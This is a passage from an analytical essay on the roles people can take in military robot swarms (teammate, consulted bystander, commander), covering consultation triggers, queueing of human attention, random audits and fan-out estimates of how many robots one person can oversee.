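Most of the early results concern robots working with other robots. With one system, Kimera-Multi, several robots can build a shared three-dimensional map in real time over a poor radio link and label the objects in it. Another project taught robots to divide up a set of places to visit. Researchers trained the software on teams of four robots with about 228 places, and it then worked for teams of 10 to 100 robots on a map of 5,659 places. Others worked out how defenders should intercept intruders at a perimeter. In the scenario at a test site in Medfield, Massachusetts, a ground robot looked for objects of interest while a quadcopter stayed out of sight and broke off to inspect whatever the ground robot found.

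Piekarski and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had done much less on how people could work as part of such a team. DCIST's own experiments with people mostly examined who would be good at it. Earlier work had found that individuals differed by up to 87.5% in two traits that matter for planning robots' paths, but task-assignment software usually treats all soldiers as identical. The DCIST researchers therefore gave operators short cognitive tests. Scores on a five-minute network puzzle were closely related to how well operators later kept an improvised radio network running while driving several ground and air vehicles. A situation awareness test predicted performance at remote driving, though each test worked only for some tasks.

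These people operated remote vehicles, so the experiments provide little evidence about humans as members of a swarm. West Point cadets may have come closer. The U.S. Army's *US Military Academy cadets collaborate with lab to enhance Soldier-robot teaming* describes their work within DCIST on adding "multi-Soldier-multi-robot teaming" to the laboratory's software, with experiments on a site of about 700 acres north of Baltimore. "Teaming" here could mean anything from soldiers sharing a tablet to robots treating soldiers as members of the swarm.

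DCIST has also described its goal in different ways. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote a version in which humans belong to the swarm. Humann and colleagues quote another, in which the swarms would "enable humans to participate in a wide range of missions". Under the second version, the swarm could consist entirely of robots, with humans as its users. Through 2020, at least, the human swarm member looks more like a goal of the programme than a result, and it is unclear whether anyone has filled the role in one of its field experiments.

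### What makes someone a member

"Human-swarm teaming" is the usual name for this field, though people use it loosely. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the subject, defines a team as a group whose members share a goal and depend on one another's work, each with a distinct role and the knowledge to fill it. The members of a swarm, by contrast, all have the same expertise and responsibilities. Taken strictly, a swarm with a human teammate is a contradiction, because no other member can replace the human. Some of the experts Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted thought the distinction between teams and swarms unhelpful, and mixed swarms already blur it, since a ground robot cannot do a quadcopter's job.

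Researchers often call robots "teammates" even when a person commands them. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues had 41 people run a simulated surveillance mission with several drones at four levels of autonomy, ranging from the person doing everything to the drones acting unless the person vetoed them. The researchers left out drones acting without a human in the loop because they expected people to supervise such drones for the foreseeable future. Their experiment is about how much to delegate, a question an outside commander also faces.

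A better test of whether the person is a teammate is whether the robots have to reorganize to fill the gap when that person leaves. Robots with an outside commander would go on coordinating as before.

The simplest way for a soldier to join the swarm is to be something the robots react to. Many swarm algorithms move each robot according to where its neighbours are. Hussein and colleagues mention an experiment in which 100 robots spread out over an area because each one moved away from the others and from obstacles. If a soldier carried a beacon that the robots treated as another robot, they would move away from the soldier and search the ground the soldier was not covering.

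DCIST had aerial robots that moved constantly to keep the rest of a team in radio contact. If a soldier were in that team, the relay drones would follow the soldier's movements without being ordered to. But if the soldier ran for cover, the drones might follow and reveal the soldier's location to the enemy. Humann and colleagues cite a similar, small-scale demonstration with real machines, in which up to three people and six drones moved through rooms close to one another.

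A person can also be a member of the swarm by exchanging information and proposals with the robots. But a swarm normally makes decisions orders of magnitude faster than a human does. The robots may divide up the search several times while a soldier reads one message. Hussein and colleagues therefore want software that would track the state of both the human and the swarm and manage what passes between them. They favour "mixed-initiative" arrangements, in which the human and the software can each change how much the robots do on their own. Such software seems necessary, but it gives its designers a good deal of influence over what the soldier knows.

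The best-tested example of such an exchange is RoboLeader, a series of simulations at the Army Research Laboratory. In the convoy version that Barnes and colleagues describe, the participant rode in one vehicle, watched for threats on all sides, and supervised a robotic ground vehicle, a drone and another crewed vehicle. When something unexpected happened, a software agent proposed a new route. Short written explanations of its reasons made people less likely to misuse the automation, while superfluous information made them perform worse. A teammate under fire would presumably be even less able to deal with long explanations.

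### One person, nine robots

The third way to take part is to steer one robot while the rest adapt to it. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (Miyauchi, Groß and Chen, April 2026) reports an experiment on this, which is one of the clearest examples of a person acting as a swarm member.

The swarm consisted of ten simulated robots, each 7 centimetres across, in a 1.5-metre square arena. Three seconds into each trial, a circular target appeared at a random place. A robot could detect the target only by entering it, and could communicate only with robots within 36 centimetres. The aim was to get all ten robots into the circle as fast as possible. Each robot explored until it found the target or received its location from a neighbour. It then kept moving for a set time while sending the location to other robots, before driving to the target.

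The researchers varied the robots' speed, the distance they kept from one another and the time they spent passing on the news. Five settings for each made 125 swarms, which took between 13 and 103 seconds to finish their task.

In the first study, 90 people watched videos online and each rated 15 swarms on a seven-point scale for warmth (how friendly or cooperative the robots seemed), competence, and how much they would like the swarm as a team. Swarms that spent longer sharing the location seemed warmer, and swarms that spread out more seemed more competent. The robots' speed made no significant difference to either rating.

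The second study put people inside the swarm. Sixteen participants each played 20 rounds of up to a minute in a laboratory, with a bonus of 50 pence for every success. Each participant controlled one robot, labelled "You" on the screen. It drove forward at the same speed as the others, and the participant could turn it left or right, tell it to broadcast the target's location, or send it to the target. Participants could not give orders to the other nine robots, which kept their usual distance from the participant's robot and treated its broadcasts like those of any other neighbour. If a participant had found the target and driven straight to it without broadcasting, the others would have had to find it for themselves.

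The participants' ratings followed the same broad pattern as the observers'. The swarms that observers had found both warm and competent scored 5.0 for warmth and 5.9 for competence, compared with 4.4 and 4.6 for those they had found neither warm nor competent. The gap was narrower than in the observers' ratings because participants rated the first group lower and the second group higher.

Miyauchi and colleagues conclude that joining a swarm changes how people see it. That may be right, but some of the fall in the first group could be a statistical effect, because scores that are high partly by luck tend to drop when measured again. The researchers picked the ten highest-scoring swarms for that group, and on average only about eleven observers had rated each one. This effect explains less of the rise in the second group, where the researchers also took the ten best-rated swarms, which were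 probably not far below the middle.

The second study did not test whether the human member helped, because it had no comparison with ten autonomous robots on the same task. Its main results are ratings of the swarm rather than finishing times. It does show that ordinary people can do the job with a simple interface, at least in a small arena without enemy fire.

In the first study, observers' preferences depended far more on how competent and warm a swarm seemed than on how fast it finished. On a common scale, the effects were 0.92 for competence, 0.74 for warmth and 0.12 for speed of completion. The same person gave all three ratings after the same video, so the ratings would tend to rise and fall together, and the true difference is probably smaller. Still, the finding should worry an army, because soldiers who choose robot teammates by impression could end up with friendly-looking but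 slow ones.

### Crewed aircraft, convoys and mixed units

Armed forces use "teaming" for many arrangements in which people and robots work side by side, but most of these look like a leader with subordinates. A fighter pilot who flies with four uncrewed aircraft, telling one to jam a radar and another to scout ahead, is still a commander despite being nearby. The pilot would be a member of the swarm if all five aircraft shared their sensor data and divided the tasks among themselves, and the other four took over the pilot's tasks when the pilot turned for home.

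The RoboLeader convoy is a clearer case. The supervisor travels with the robots and faces the same dangers, but ranks above both the vehicles and the software agent, which submits proposals for the supervisor to consider. Barnes and colleagues draw these arrangements as a pyramid with the human at the top.

Soldiers in army units that include robots can be members of the swarm or just users of its data. The U.S. Army's *Army looks to enhance mission command with robotic swarms* (2019) describes swarms of ground and air robots that would give small units "manned-unmanned teaming", with data flowing quickly from the swarm back to the soldiers. The soldiers become members when the robots also respond to what the soldiers see and do.

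Humann and colleagues' computer model of a surveillance mission is a borderline case of a human teammate. Fixed-wing drones sweep a field for possible dangers, quadcopters photograph them, and people judge from the photographs how serious each threat is. The people do essential work, and the model accounts for their fatigue. But they act last, so unless their judgments change where the drones go next, the drones would fly much the same routes without them.

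| Arrangement | What the robots respond to | The person's place |
|---|---|---|
| Participant steering one of ten robots | The position and broadcasts of that robot | Member |
| Soldier whom relay drones keep in contact | The soldier's movements | Member |
| Pilot who assigns tasks to uncrewed aircraft | Orders | Leader with subordinates |
| Pilot who shares tasks and sensor data with them | Orders, movements and data | Member, perhaps also leader |
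| Supervisor in the RoboLeader convoy | Decisions on proposed routes | Leader with subordinates |
| Small unit that only receives a swarm's data | Nothing the unit does | Outside the swarm |

Only the first of these is an experiment in which a person was clearly a member of the swarm, and its robots were simulated. The two cases in which a person clearly led are easier to build, because the robots only have to understand orders. A robot that responds to a human teammate has to track where the person is and what they are doing, which is difficult in smoke or rubble.

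### Whether a teammate is still in charge

Hälterlein thinks teaming changes what a commander is. The argument starts from complexity science, which treats a swarm as a "complex adaptive system" whose many parts react to one another and to their surroundings, with no part in charge. Once humans and robots exchange information and influence each other, the human becomes part of the system too. The result is a new hybrid whose structure keeps adjusting to conditions. Hälterlein writes that the commander in this hybrid is "reduced" to a node in a "network of ordering without orderers", a phrase borrowed from the scholars Michael Dillon and Julian Reid.

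Hälterlein traces this idea to American military thinking of the 1990s, when officers and analysts began to doubt that anyone could control a modern battle directly. In a 1996 manual, the US Marine Corps described command and control as a process of continuous adaptation. Major John Schmitt, who led the manual's revision, said the aim was to keep the organisation "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'", because it is most creative and flexible there. On this view, a commander must intervene enough to limit the risk of disaster, but not so much that it destroys what makes a swarm useful.

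Soldiers have always worked in teams without losing their ranks. A squad leader is a member of the squad and still gives the orders. Barnes and colleagues, writing eight years before Hälterlein, similarly held that a software agent always remains subordinate to its human supervisor, much as a soldier is to a commander. People and software can share decisions if the rules settle beforehand who has the final say on each kind of decision. For instance, a robot might swerve to avoid a collision without asking, while a human can take back authority to stop it firing on friendly troops.

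Hälterlein's main example, OFFSET, does little to support the argument. Information flowed in both directions, but the robots took their tasks from a central program that a human operator directed. Two-way communication does not make the operator an equal node in the swarm, since a general also receives reports from the front.

DCIST's research on assigning tasks would have been a better example. Its researchers wanted software that could divide work within a mixed team of people and robots, so they needed mathematical models of the people, covering traits such as a soldier's fatigue, weapons, training and mental workload. Software that uses this information to decide what a soldier should do next treats the soldier as a node in a fairly literal sense. The soldier would still answer to a lieutenant and could presumably refuse the software's suggestions, but a tired soldier who gets sensible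 ones all day may stop asking where they come from.

Barnes and colleagues also concede that in a fast-changing battle it may not be practical for a human to agree to each decision, and that with many robots effective supervision may be difficult or impossible. For an incoming missile, they describe a system that the operator can override only until a time limit, after which the defences fire automatically. The operator still outranks the system after the deadline but can no longer change what happens.

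A team can therefore still have ranks, and Hälterlein's phrase goes too far if it means that authority disappears. It is more persuasive as a warning that authority is of little use to someone who cannot exercise it in time. Membership does not confer authority either, since a private could be a full member of a swarm and have no right to redirect it.

### What a teammate can know, change and stop

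A teammate's knowledge is detailed but local. The soldier in the street would recognise the frightened teenager in the doorway, but probably has no idea what the robots two streets away are doing. Even nearby robots can be hard to understand. Piekarski and colleagues explain that one robot's movement can set off a complicated chain of events that changes the shape of the whole swarm, and that this change may carry a message the human needs to understand quickly.

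A shared map like Kimera-Multi's could give the teammate a wider view. But a soldier who is studying a map is not watching the street, and watching the street was the main reason for being there. (Later experiments on local and overhead views bear on how much this matters.)

Danger and stress make a teammate's job even harder. Humann and colleagues expect that human commanders would often be on site with their robots. They cite non-combat experiments in which people showed more physical signs of stress around real robots than around simulated ones, and more with larger swarms than with smaller ones. Simulations, including the study with one steered robot, may therefore make a teammate's job look easier than it would be.

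A teammate can quickly change what happens nearby, but redirecting the whole swarm is harder. A soldier who finds a blocked alley can tell the closest robots at once, and they can pass it on. SIPRI (2019) argues that human control of swarms has real limits because swarms operate as collectives, and a person who is one member among many has less control than most. In the one-robot study, a participant who wanted the swarm to do something other than find the target had no way to tell it. A teammate could also have a commander's controls, but would then have to direct the swarm while trying to stay alive.

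Being part of a swarm does not by itself give a person a way to stop it. A soldier might switch off the nearest robot by hand while the other twenty-nine carry on. The soldier needs a separate emergency signal that reaches all of them, and the authority to use it. Even then, the soldier has a strong reason to let the swarm run for too long, because stopping it could be dangerous if the robots are the soldier's only protection from the enemy.

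The human teammate may also be killed. DCIST's researchers designed their algorithms so that a team could lose any of its robots and keep going. This is excellent in a group of machines, but in a swarm with a human member, the robots could continue the mission after the only person close enough to see a mistake had died. If only that person could send the stop signal, nobody could call the robots back.

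## The case for a person consulted only when the swarm needs guidance

A soldier inside a swarm is in danger, and a commander outside it may have to watch a screen for hours while little happens. A bystander avoids both problems and can do other work until the swarm requests guidance.

The argument for this role is that human attention is scarcer than robots, so a swarm should use it only when a person's answer could change the outcome. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, calls attention "the budget" and reports that interpreting information took 77% of the human effort in Predator operations. An aircraft that flew itself would therefore still leave people with most of the work.

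Sycara's group built software to reduce that work. Six robots each produced 15 minutes of video, and the software ranked the frames by how much ground each one showed that earlier frames had missed. The first ten frames covered 70% of the area and the first hundred covered 99%. People with this ranked queue made significantly fewer errors than people without it and performed no worse overall, so people can sometimes do better by looking at less footage. But the software didn't measure importance. Once a frame had covered a room, later pictures of that room scored nothing, even if somebody had since walked into it.

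In ordinary remote control, a person uses a robot to get something done. Fong (2001), in *Collaborative Control*, reversed this for remotely driven vehicles by having the robot ask the person questions and use the answers to make up for what its software does badly. For example, a vehicle might ask whether the green shape ahead is a bush it can push through. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, Asker of Questions*, studied people using such a system and found that the dialogue helped them understand the robot's difficulties, but that their help was "a limited resource that must be carefully managed". In a swarm, many robots compete for that help.

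### CODE, the nearest military case

Of the well-documented military projects, DARPA's CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) programme comes closest to giving a person this role. A denied environment is airspace where an enemy jams radio links and satellite navigation. According to DARPA's *CODE*, most unmanned aircraft at the time needed a pilot and a sensor operator continuously, as well as many analysts. CODE's aircraft would instead assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend actions for the whole team, and a mission supervisor would approve or reject them.

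DARPA (2015) also let the supervisor tell the team to collect more data. This matters because someone who can only say yes or no has to guess when the evidence is poor. DARPA hoped that one person could command six or more aircraft this way.

The supervisor could also initiate tasks. In an example from DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016), the supervisor circles a few aircraft on a display, says "This is Group 1", circles part of the map and tells Group 1 to search it. The software plans how to divide the search among those aircraft and reassign their old tasks to the others. It then either carries out the plan at once or waits for approval, depending on rules that people set before the mission. The developers also worked on showing how the new plan would affect the rest of the mission.

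The first large test of this approach with real aircraft lasted three weeks in 2018 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft received objectives from a human commander and searched for targets, both planned and unexpected, that were protected by simulated air defences. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) says the aircraft began under a supervisor and kept to the mission plan's intent when communications failed.

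In February 2019, six Tigershark drones flew four demonstration runs at the same site with as many as 14 simulated aircraft. DARPA (2019) acknowledges that the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft it had in mind. The tests therefore show that the software could coordinate a team, but not how well it would do so with faster aircraft, which would leave the supervisor less time to answer.

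CODE is an imperfect example of this role. A mission team tracked the aircraft on a map throughout the final demonstration instead of waiting elsewhere to be consulted. Scott Wierzbanowski, who managed the programme in its later years, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*The Looming Swarm*, 2019) that the operator was "more at the strategist level or an oversight level" and provided commander's intent, which describes an outside commander well. CODE also counts as a swarm only under the broad definition, although DARPA's announcement of the final demonstration used the word.

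Consultation largely stopped when the enemy began jamming. Defense One's *The US Military's Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test* (2018) reports that the software could find short openings in the radio spectrum for essential messages, but questions whether an armed drone with so little bandwidth could send enough for a commander to make an informed choice. Sycara's ranked pictures could partly solve this, since ten still frames take roughly a ten-thousandth of the bandwidth of the video they replace. The frames might well be enough to tell a truck from a bus, but they are less likely to show whether the people beside it are loading weapons or furniture, because telling the difference can depend on seeing how they move.

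DARPA's accounts of the tests also don't include how many recommendations supervisors received or rejected. CODE therefore shows that aircraft can propose actions to a person, but provides little evidence about whether they propose the right ones. After the programme ended, its software passed to the Navy and then to the Air Force's Golden Horde project on weapons that cooperate in flight. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, quotes an officer on that project describing the ability to sense the surroundings and report that "something has changed".

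### How a machine can decide to ask

The simplest way to decide when a swarm should ask for guidance is to write a list of triggers in advance. A drone might have to ask before it leaves the valley, comes within 200 metres of a school or switches from searching to tracking. CODE's mission rules worked like this. An officer who reads the list knows exactly when to expect a question, but the list will produce some pointless questions and miss situations nobody foresaw.

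Alternatively, the robot can ask for guidance when its software is uncertain. Image-recognition software usually gives each possible label a score, and a drone could ask whenever the best score is below, say, 90%. But these scores are often poorly calibrated. A program may be right only 70% of the time on answers it scores at 90%.

A statistical method called conformal prediction corrects for this. Suppose engineers have 200 correctly labeled pictures of vehicles and want a cutoff that the right label will meet at least 90% of the time. They run the software on all 200 and set the cutoff so that the right label scores at or above it in 181 of them, slightly more than 90% to allow for the limited sample. If the cutoff is 0.15 and the software gives a new vehicle in the valley 0.80 for truck, 0.12 for bus and 0.08 for ambulance, only "truck" meets the cutoff, so the drone proceeds. The next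 vehicle gets 0.55 for truck, 0.35 for ambulance and 0.10 for bus. Both "truck" and "ambulance" meet the cutoff, so the drone sends the person a picture and asks which is right.

Researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind applied this to robots directed by language models in 2023, in a method called KnowNo. If someone tells such a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, both options remain and the robot asks which to use. A later planner called S-ATLAS extends the approach to teams, in which each robot chooses its next action when it is certain enough and seeks help otherwise. Both methods replace an arbitrary confidence score with an error rate that the user can choose, though they are far from battlefield use.

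Neither triggers nor uncertainty take account of what a mistake would cost. A drone that is 60% sure which side of a barn to photograph first should just pick one, while a drone that is 95% sure a vehicle is not an ambulance may still need to ask. The robot can therefore compare the expected loss from acting alone with the cost of asking and waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the robot's choice is wrong, *q* the chance that the person's would be, *L* the loss from a wrong choice, *c* the cost of taking up the person's attention, *d* the cost of each minute's delay and *w* the expected wait in minutes. The robot should ask when

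(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c* + *d* × *w*

Suppose the robot is wrong 10% of the time and the person 2%, and the penalties are 100 points for a mistake, 1 for taking the person's attention and 2 for each minute of delay. Asking reduces the average penalty for mistakes by 8 points. If an answer takes two and a half minutes, attention and delay add 6 points, so the robot should ask. If it takes five minutes, they add 11, so the robot should act alone. This method is sensible, but it means the robots make more decisions alone as the person gets busier and slower to answer, which in a battle may be when human judgment is most useful.

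Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, argue that an agent should follow a strategy, a planned sequence of steps that depends on what happens, rather than decide just once whether to ask a person. The agent can pass a decision to a person, take it back, or change what it has agreed with its teammates so that they lose less while they wait. A drone could ask about a truck, have its neighbours postpone the next stage of the search, and take back the decision if the delay became too harmful. The researchers find the best sequence using Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of successive choices under uncertainty. They tested the approach partly in software that helped a research group with its daily activities.

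An office assistant can roughly estimate the value of a colleague's wasted time. The robot's calculation depends on *L*, the harm of attacking an ambulance by mistake, which is much harder to estimate. If *L* is set very high, the robot will ask about every vehicle it sees, but with a modest value it will sometimes not ask about an ambulance. Fixed triggers are better for decisions of that kind, and the calculation is better for the hundreds of small ones.

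### Forty robots and one person

Suppose 40 robots are searching a valley, and each sends the person a question every 20 minutes on average. The person then receives 2 questions a minute. If an answer takes 25 seconds on average, the person can answer 2.4 questions a minute, which seems to leave a comfortable margin.

A person who can answer an average of 2.4 questions a minute will still develop a backlog when the swarm sends an average of 2 a minute, because the questions arrive unevenly. In the standard model of a queue, questions arrive at random, the time each one takes also varies at random, and the person answers them in order. The average time from question to answer is then 1 divided by the difference between the two rates, or 1 ÷ (2.4 − 2) = 2.5 minutes. On average, the person spends only 25 seconds of that time thinking about the question. About one question in seven takes more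 than five minutes to be answered.

| Robots | Questions per minute | Average time from question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| 30 | 1.5 | 1.1 minutes |
| 40 | 2.0 | 2.5 minutes |
| 45 | 2.25 | 6.7 minutes |
| 47 | 2.35 | 20 minutes |
| 48 or more | 2.4 or more | Grows without limit |

With 80 robots, 4 questions arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 1.6 a minute, reaching 96 after an hour. In practice, a robot waiting for an answer might not ask anything else, so the backlog would stop growing. But if each robot works for 20 minutes after an answer before it asks again, the average wait settles at around 13 minutes, and the robots spend about 40% of their time waiting.

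With forty robots, the person in this example spends five-sixths of their time answering questions, so they are hardly a bystander. They would have 80% of their time free for other work only if each robot asked no more than about once every 83 minutes.

The 25-second answering time is also optimistic for someone who has other work. Hussein and Abbass cite research showing that people can take a long time to regain their grasp of the main task after an interruption, and that frequent switching makes them slower and more prone to error. If each answer took 30 seconds, the person could handle only 2 questions a minute, and forty robots would be enough to make the queue grow without limit.

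Each extra question also delays the ones behind it. In the forty-robot queue, one more question adds about 15 minutes of total waiting, only 2.5 of them for the robot that asked. A robot that counted only its own delay would ask too often. In the earlier points example, asking would save 8 points but lose the swarm about 31.

Real questions would probably be less spread out than random ones, because robots in the same place see the same things. If all forty noticed an unfamiliar vehicle at once and each asked about it, the person would need nearly 17 minutes to answer the same question forty times. The swarm should obviously combine these into one question. Scharre makes a related point in an interview in Roght (2017), in *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*: a person can handle only a single-digit number of vehicles that each check in for instructions, but can give a task to a swarm of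 1,000 as easily as to one of 50. This suggests that the consulted role depends on the swarm asking as a group. (Estimates of how many robots one person can handle, known as fan-out, come in the next section.)

Sorting the questions better may also help. Sycara describes two experiments in which people searched for disaster victims with a team of robots that kept breaking down. In the first, all the faults took about the same time to fix, so the order of repairs should have made no difference. One group had an alarm panel listing every faulty robot, another had software that sent them to the robot that had waited longest, and a third had no help. Both kinds of help worked, but the alarm panel worked better.

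In the second experiment, some faults took longer to fix than others, so the software could put the quickest repairs first. People who followed that order fixed about as many robots as those with the alarm panel. They also did well on missed victims and mental workload, as did people who took the faults in order of arrival. Scheduling helped, though less than the theory predicted, so a swarm should probably show the person the whole list of questions rather than one at a time. Putting the quickest first would also be a bad rule if a slower question was urgent, such as one about an ambulance.

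Two people can answer questions faster if they share a queue. When each looks after forty robots separately, they take 2.5 minutes per question on average. With one queue for all eighty, the average falls to about 1.4 minutes, because neither is idle while the other has a backlog. An army could staff the role like a call centre, with whoever is free taking the next question. However, the person who answers may know nothing about the last question from the same valley.

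### The questions that never arrive

The main objection to this role is that the swarm's software selects which cases the person judges. It refers only the cases in which its confidence is low, so the person doesn't see its confident mistakes, such as an ambulance labeled "truck" with a score of 0.98.

Conformal prediction does not solve this. Its guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the ones that the engineers used to set the cutoff, and an enemy will try to make sure they don't. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the error rate can be higher when the robot acts alone. Suppose the robot's options include the correct label for 90 of 100 vehicles, and it asks for help with 50 of the 100. If the correct label is always among the options when it asks, all ten failures are among the other 50. The robot is then wrong in a fifth of the cases it handles alone, even though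 the method meets its 90 percent guarantee.

An enemy who understood the rules for when the swarm asks for guidance could use convincing decoys to keep it from asking. The enemy could also scatter a few dozen strange objects across the valley, which would fill the queue with questions and leave the person too busy to answer the important ones.

Even when the swarm does ask for guidance, its question influences the answer. If a drone asks whether a vehicle is a truck or a bus, the question leaves out the possibility that it is an ambulance. Hussein and Abbass cite an experiment in which people in a simulated emergency followed a robot's directions even when it led them to the exit by a roundabout route. Someone who has just opened a message from a swarm has even less information to check its suggestion against.

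Defenders of the role can reply that the swarm should be required to ask the person some questions, however certain its software is. This works well if the trigger is hard for the swarm to misjudge, such as the release of a weapon or the passing of an hour, but badly if it depends on the judgment that is in doubt. For example, a swarm required to ask before approaching an ambulance won't ask if its software mistakes the ambulance for a truck.

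Random audits deal with that problem more directly. The swarm sends the person a random sample of its high-confidence decisions, and the person checks them without seeing the software's confidence scores. If 5% of these decisions are wrong, 59 audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake, provided the person recognises it. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires 299 audits. In the forty-robot example, six audits an hour would raise the average response time from 2.5 to 3.3 minutes, and at that rate 59 audits would take almost ten hours. Audits could therefore show over many missions that a swarm is unreliable, but they are unlikely to catch a rare mistake before it does harm.

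Another reply is that the person should be able to interrupt the swarm at any time. This power is worth having, but someone who is not watching will seldom know when to use it. Bart Russell, a DARPA programme manager quoted in DSIAC's *Enabling Human Control of Autonomous Partners*, describes the same problem in systems that reduce workload by passing on less information. "Limiting information erodes situational awareness", Russell says, which makes it hard for operators to know how to adapt when the software fails.

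The three safeguards work best together, though each uses some of the attention the role is meant to save. With enough mandatory questions, audits and status reports, the bystander becomes a commander who looks at the screen less often. This arrangement may still work well for mapping a flood or patrolling a fence, where most mistakes do little harm and somebody can correct them later, but it is a poor choice when a single high-confidence mistake could kill people.

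### Moving between roles during a mission

Few people would remain consulted bystanders for a whole mission. An officer who sends thirty drones to find a damaged truck begins as an outside commander, drawing the search area and setting limits. Once the search is under way, the officer turns to other work and becomes a consulted bystander. An hour later, a drone sends a query about a vehicle. The officer sees villagers gathering around it, takes command again and moves the swarm back. If a patrol then goes to recover the truck and the drones rearrange themselves around the patrol, its soldiers become teammates.

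Either a person or the software has to trigger each change. Hussein and Abbass distinguish adaptable systems, in which the person decides how much the machines do alone, from adaptive systems, in which the software decides. An adaptable system gives the person another job. An adaptive system avoids this but gives the software the power to delegate, which could turn a commander into a bystander without the commander's agreement. A mixed-initiative system might let the software make changes only in special circumstances, such as when time is very short, and leave them to the person otherwise.

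The software could reasonably call the person in at any time, since the worst result is a wasted minute. Letting it send the person away is riskier. A good rule might be that either the software or the person can increase human involvement but only the person can reduce it, although a swarm about to lose its radio link may have to continue without the person.

A commander can become a bystander just by looking away from the screen. Taking command again is much harder, because the bystander has to find out where the drones are, what they have seen and what they are about to do, all while the drones keep operating. The swarm could help by sending a short summary with each question and, where the situation allows, slowing down during the handover.

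The officer's understanding of when the drones need approval also has to match the rules they are operating under. If the officer expects the drones to request approval before following a vehicle out of the valley, but their rules let them follow it without approval, nobody decides whether they should. CODE's aircraft switched from supervised to unsupervised flight when they lost communications, so the supervisor would have had to infer the change from the loss of contact.

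### What a consulted bystander can know, change and stop

When consulted, a bystander may know more about one vehicle than a commander who is watching thirty drones, but between consultations they may know almost nothing. Silence from the swarm could mean that all is well, that the software has made an error it failed to detect, or that the link is dead. A regular status signal would reveal a dead link, but it wouldn't show whether the software was right.

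A person in this role has real influence over the decisions that the swarm refers to them, because it waits for their answer and can act on it straight away, but they have little influence over anything else. A bystander who wants to move the search to the next valley needs a commander's controls, like those CODE's supervisors had, and enough knowledge of the mission to use them well.

If the swarm has to ask before acting, the bystander can easily stop it by refusing, provided the swarm does not treat a late answer as permission. To stop something the swarm never asked about, the bystander needs a reason to intervene and an emergency signal, which can be the same one a commander would use. The bystander may have to learn of that reason from someone else, such as a patrol that radios in after seeing drones circling an ambulance, and may have three minutes of other questions to get through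 before picking up the radio.

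## How many robots one person can oversee

If one person can follow a hundred robots, an army has little reason to involve that person only when the robots need guidance. If the limit is closer to ten, most of a large swarm will go unwatched even when an officer formally commands it.

People who claim that one operator can control many drones often don't distinguish between giving the swarm an order, following what it does, and judging each action that could do serious harm. An officer might take five seconds to order a hundred drones into a valley, lose track of most of them within a minute, and then need several minutes to decide whether one of them may attack.

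### Fan-out

The usual estimate of how many robots one person can handle is fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003. Taranta and colleagues explain that it depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the robot.

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

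Suppose a drone can search for 180 seconds before it needs a new area, and the operator takes 20 seconds to assign one. The operator can then direct nine other drones before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is 10.

An operator at this limit has no spare time. If the operator needs another 10 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, interaction time rises to 30 seconds and fan-out drops to 7. If better software lets each drone work alone for ten minutes, fan-out rises to 31 with 20-second interactions. Taranta and colleagues cite research in which one person could command eight to twelve robots, and other work in which people could supervise only a few aircraft without automatic route planning and obstacle avoidance.

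The formula also leaves out uneven timing. In the earlier example of robots that ask a question every 20 minutes and get a 25-second answer, the formula gives a fan-out of 49, but with 45 robots the average wait is already nearly seven minutes.

A team can exceed its fan-out without a collapse in performance. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, cite experiments in which performance per robot fell smoothly as the team grew. People can give each robot less time when they are busy and more when they are not. A fan-out figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the standard of performance someone has chosen to accept, and an army can always raise the figure by lowering that standard.

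### Why one order can cover a whole swarm

Fan-out applies when a person deals with robots one at a time. Michael Lewis and colleagues made a broader distinction, based on how the person's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*. They borrowed big O notation from computer science, where it describes how quickly computing time grows with the size of the problem.

| How effort grows | Notation | Example with aircraft |
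|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | O(1) | Drawing one search area for all of them |
| In proportion to the number of robots | O(*n*) | Setting a route for each |
| Faster than in proportion | O(>*n*) | Adjusting the routes so that all of them attack at the same moment |

Adding robots increases the operator's effort fastest when the robots' actions depend on one another and the operator has to coordinate them. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it, then return to the first. With aircraft, delaying one attack route may mean delaying the rest. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs whose timing could clash, and twenty form 190.

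Commanding a swarm as a whole is meant to keep the operator's effort constant as the swarm grows, by leaving coordination to the robots. This succeeded in OFFSET, where an operator could use nine icons to put every available robot to work. Hussein and colleagues also describe experiments in which the number of human instructions, or the workload, did not change significantly with swarm size.

An order that takes the same effort to give to ten robots as to a thousand has to be fairly simple. Sycara and Lewis concede that swarms which coordinate through local rules have their behaviour "baked in" when engineers design them, and that people find them difficult to influence later. The operator's effort also stays constant only while the software works. If thirty robots get stuck, the operator has to find and rescue them one at a time.

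Sycara and Lewis list "approving targets" among the tasks whose effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. An operator can therefore order a mission with little effort and still have a great deal of work approving its targets.

### The workload of OFFSET's commanders

The best evidence from real robots comes from *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023). They measured the workload of the people who directed Raytheon BBN's swarm during OFFSET's final experiment. They answer the title's question "Yes!", and Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers "Absolutely".

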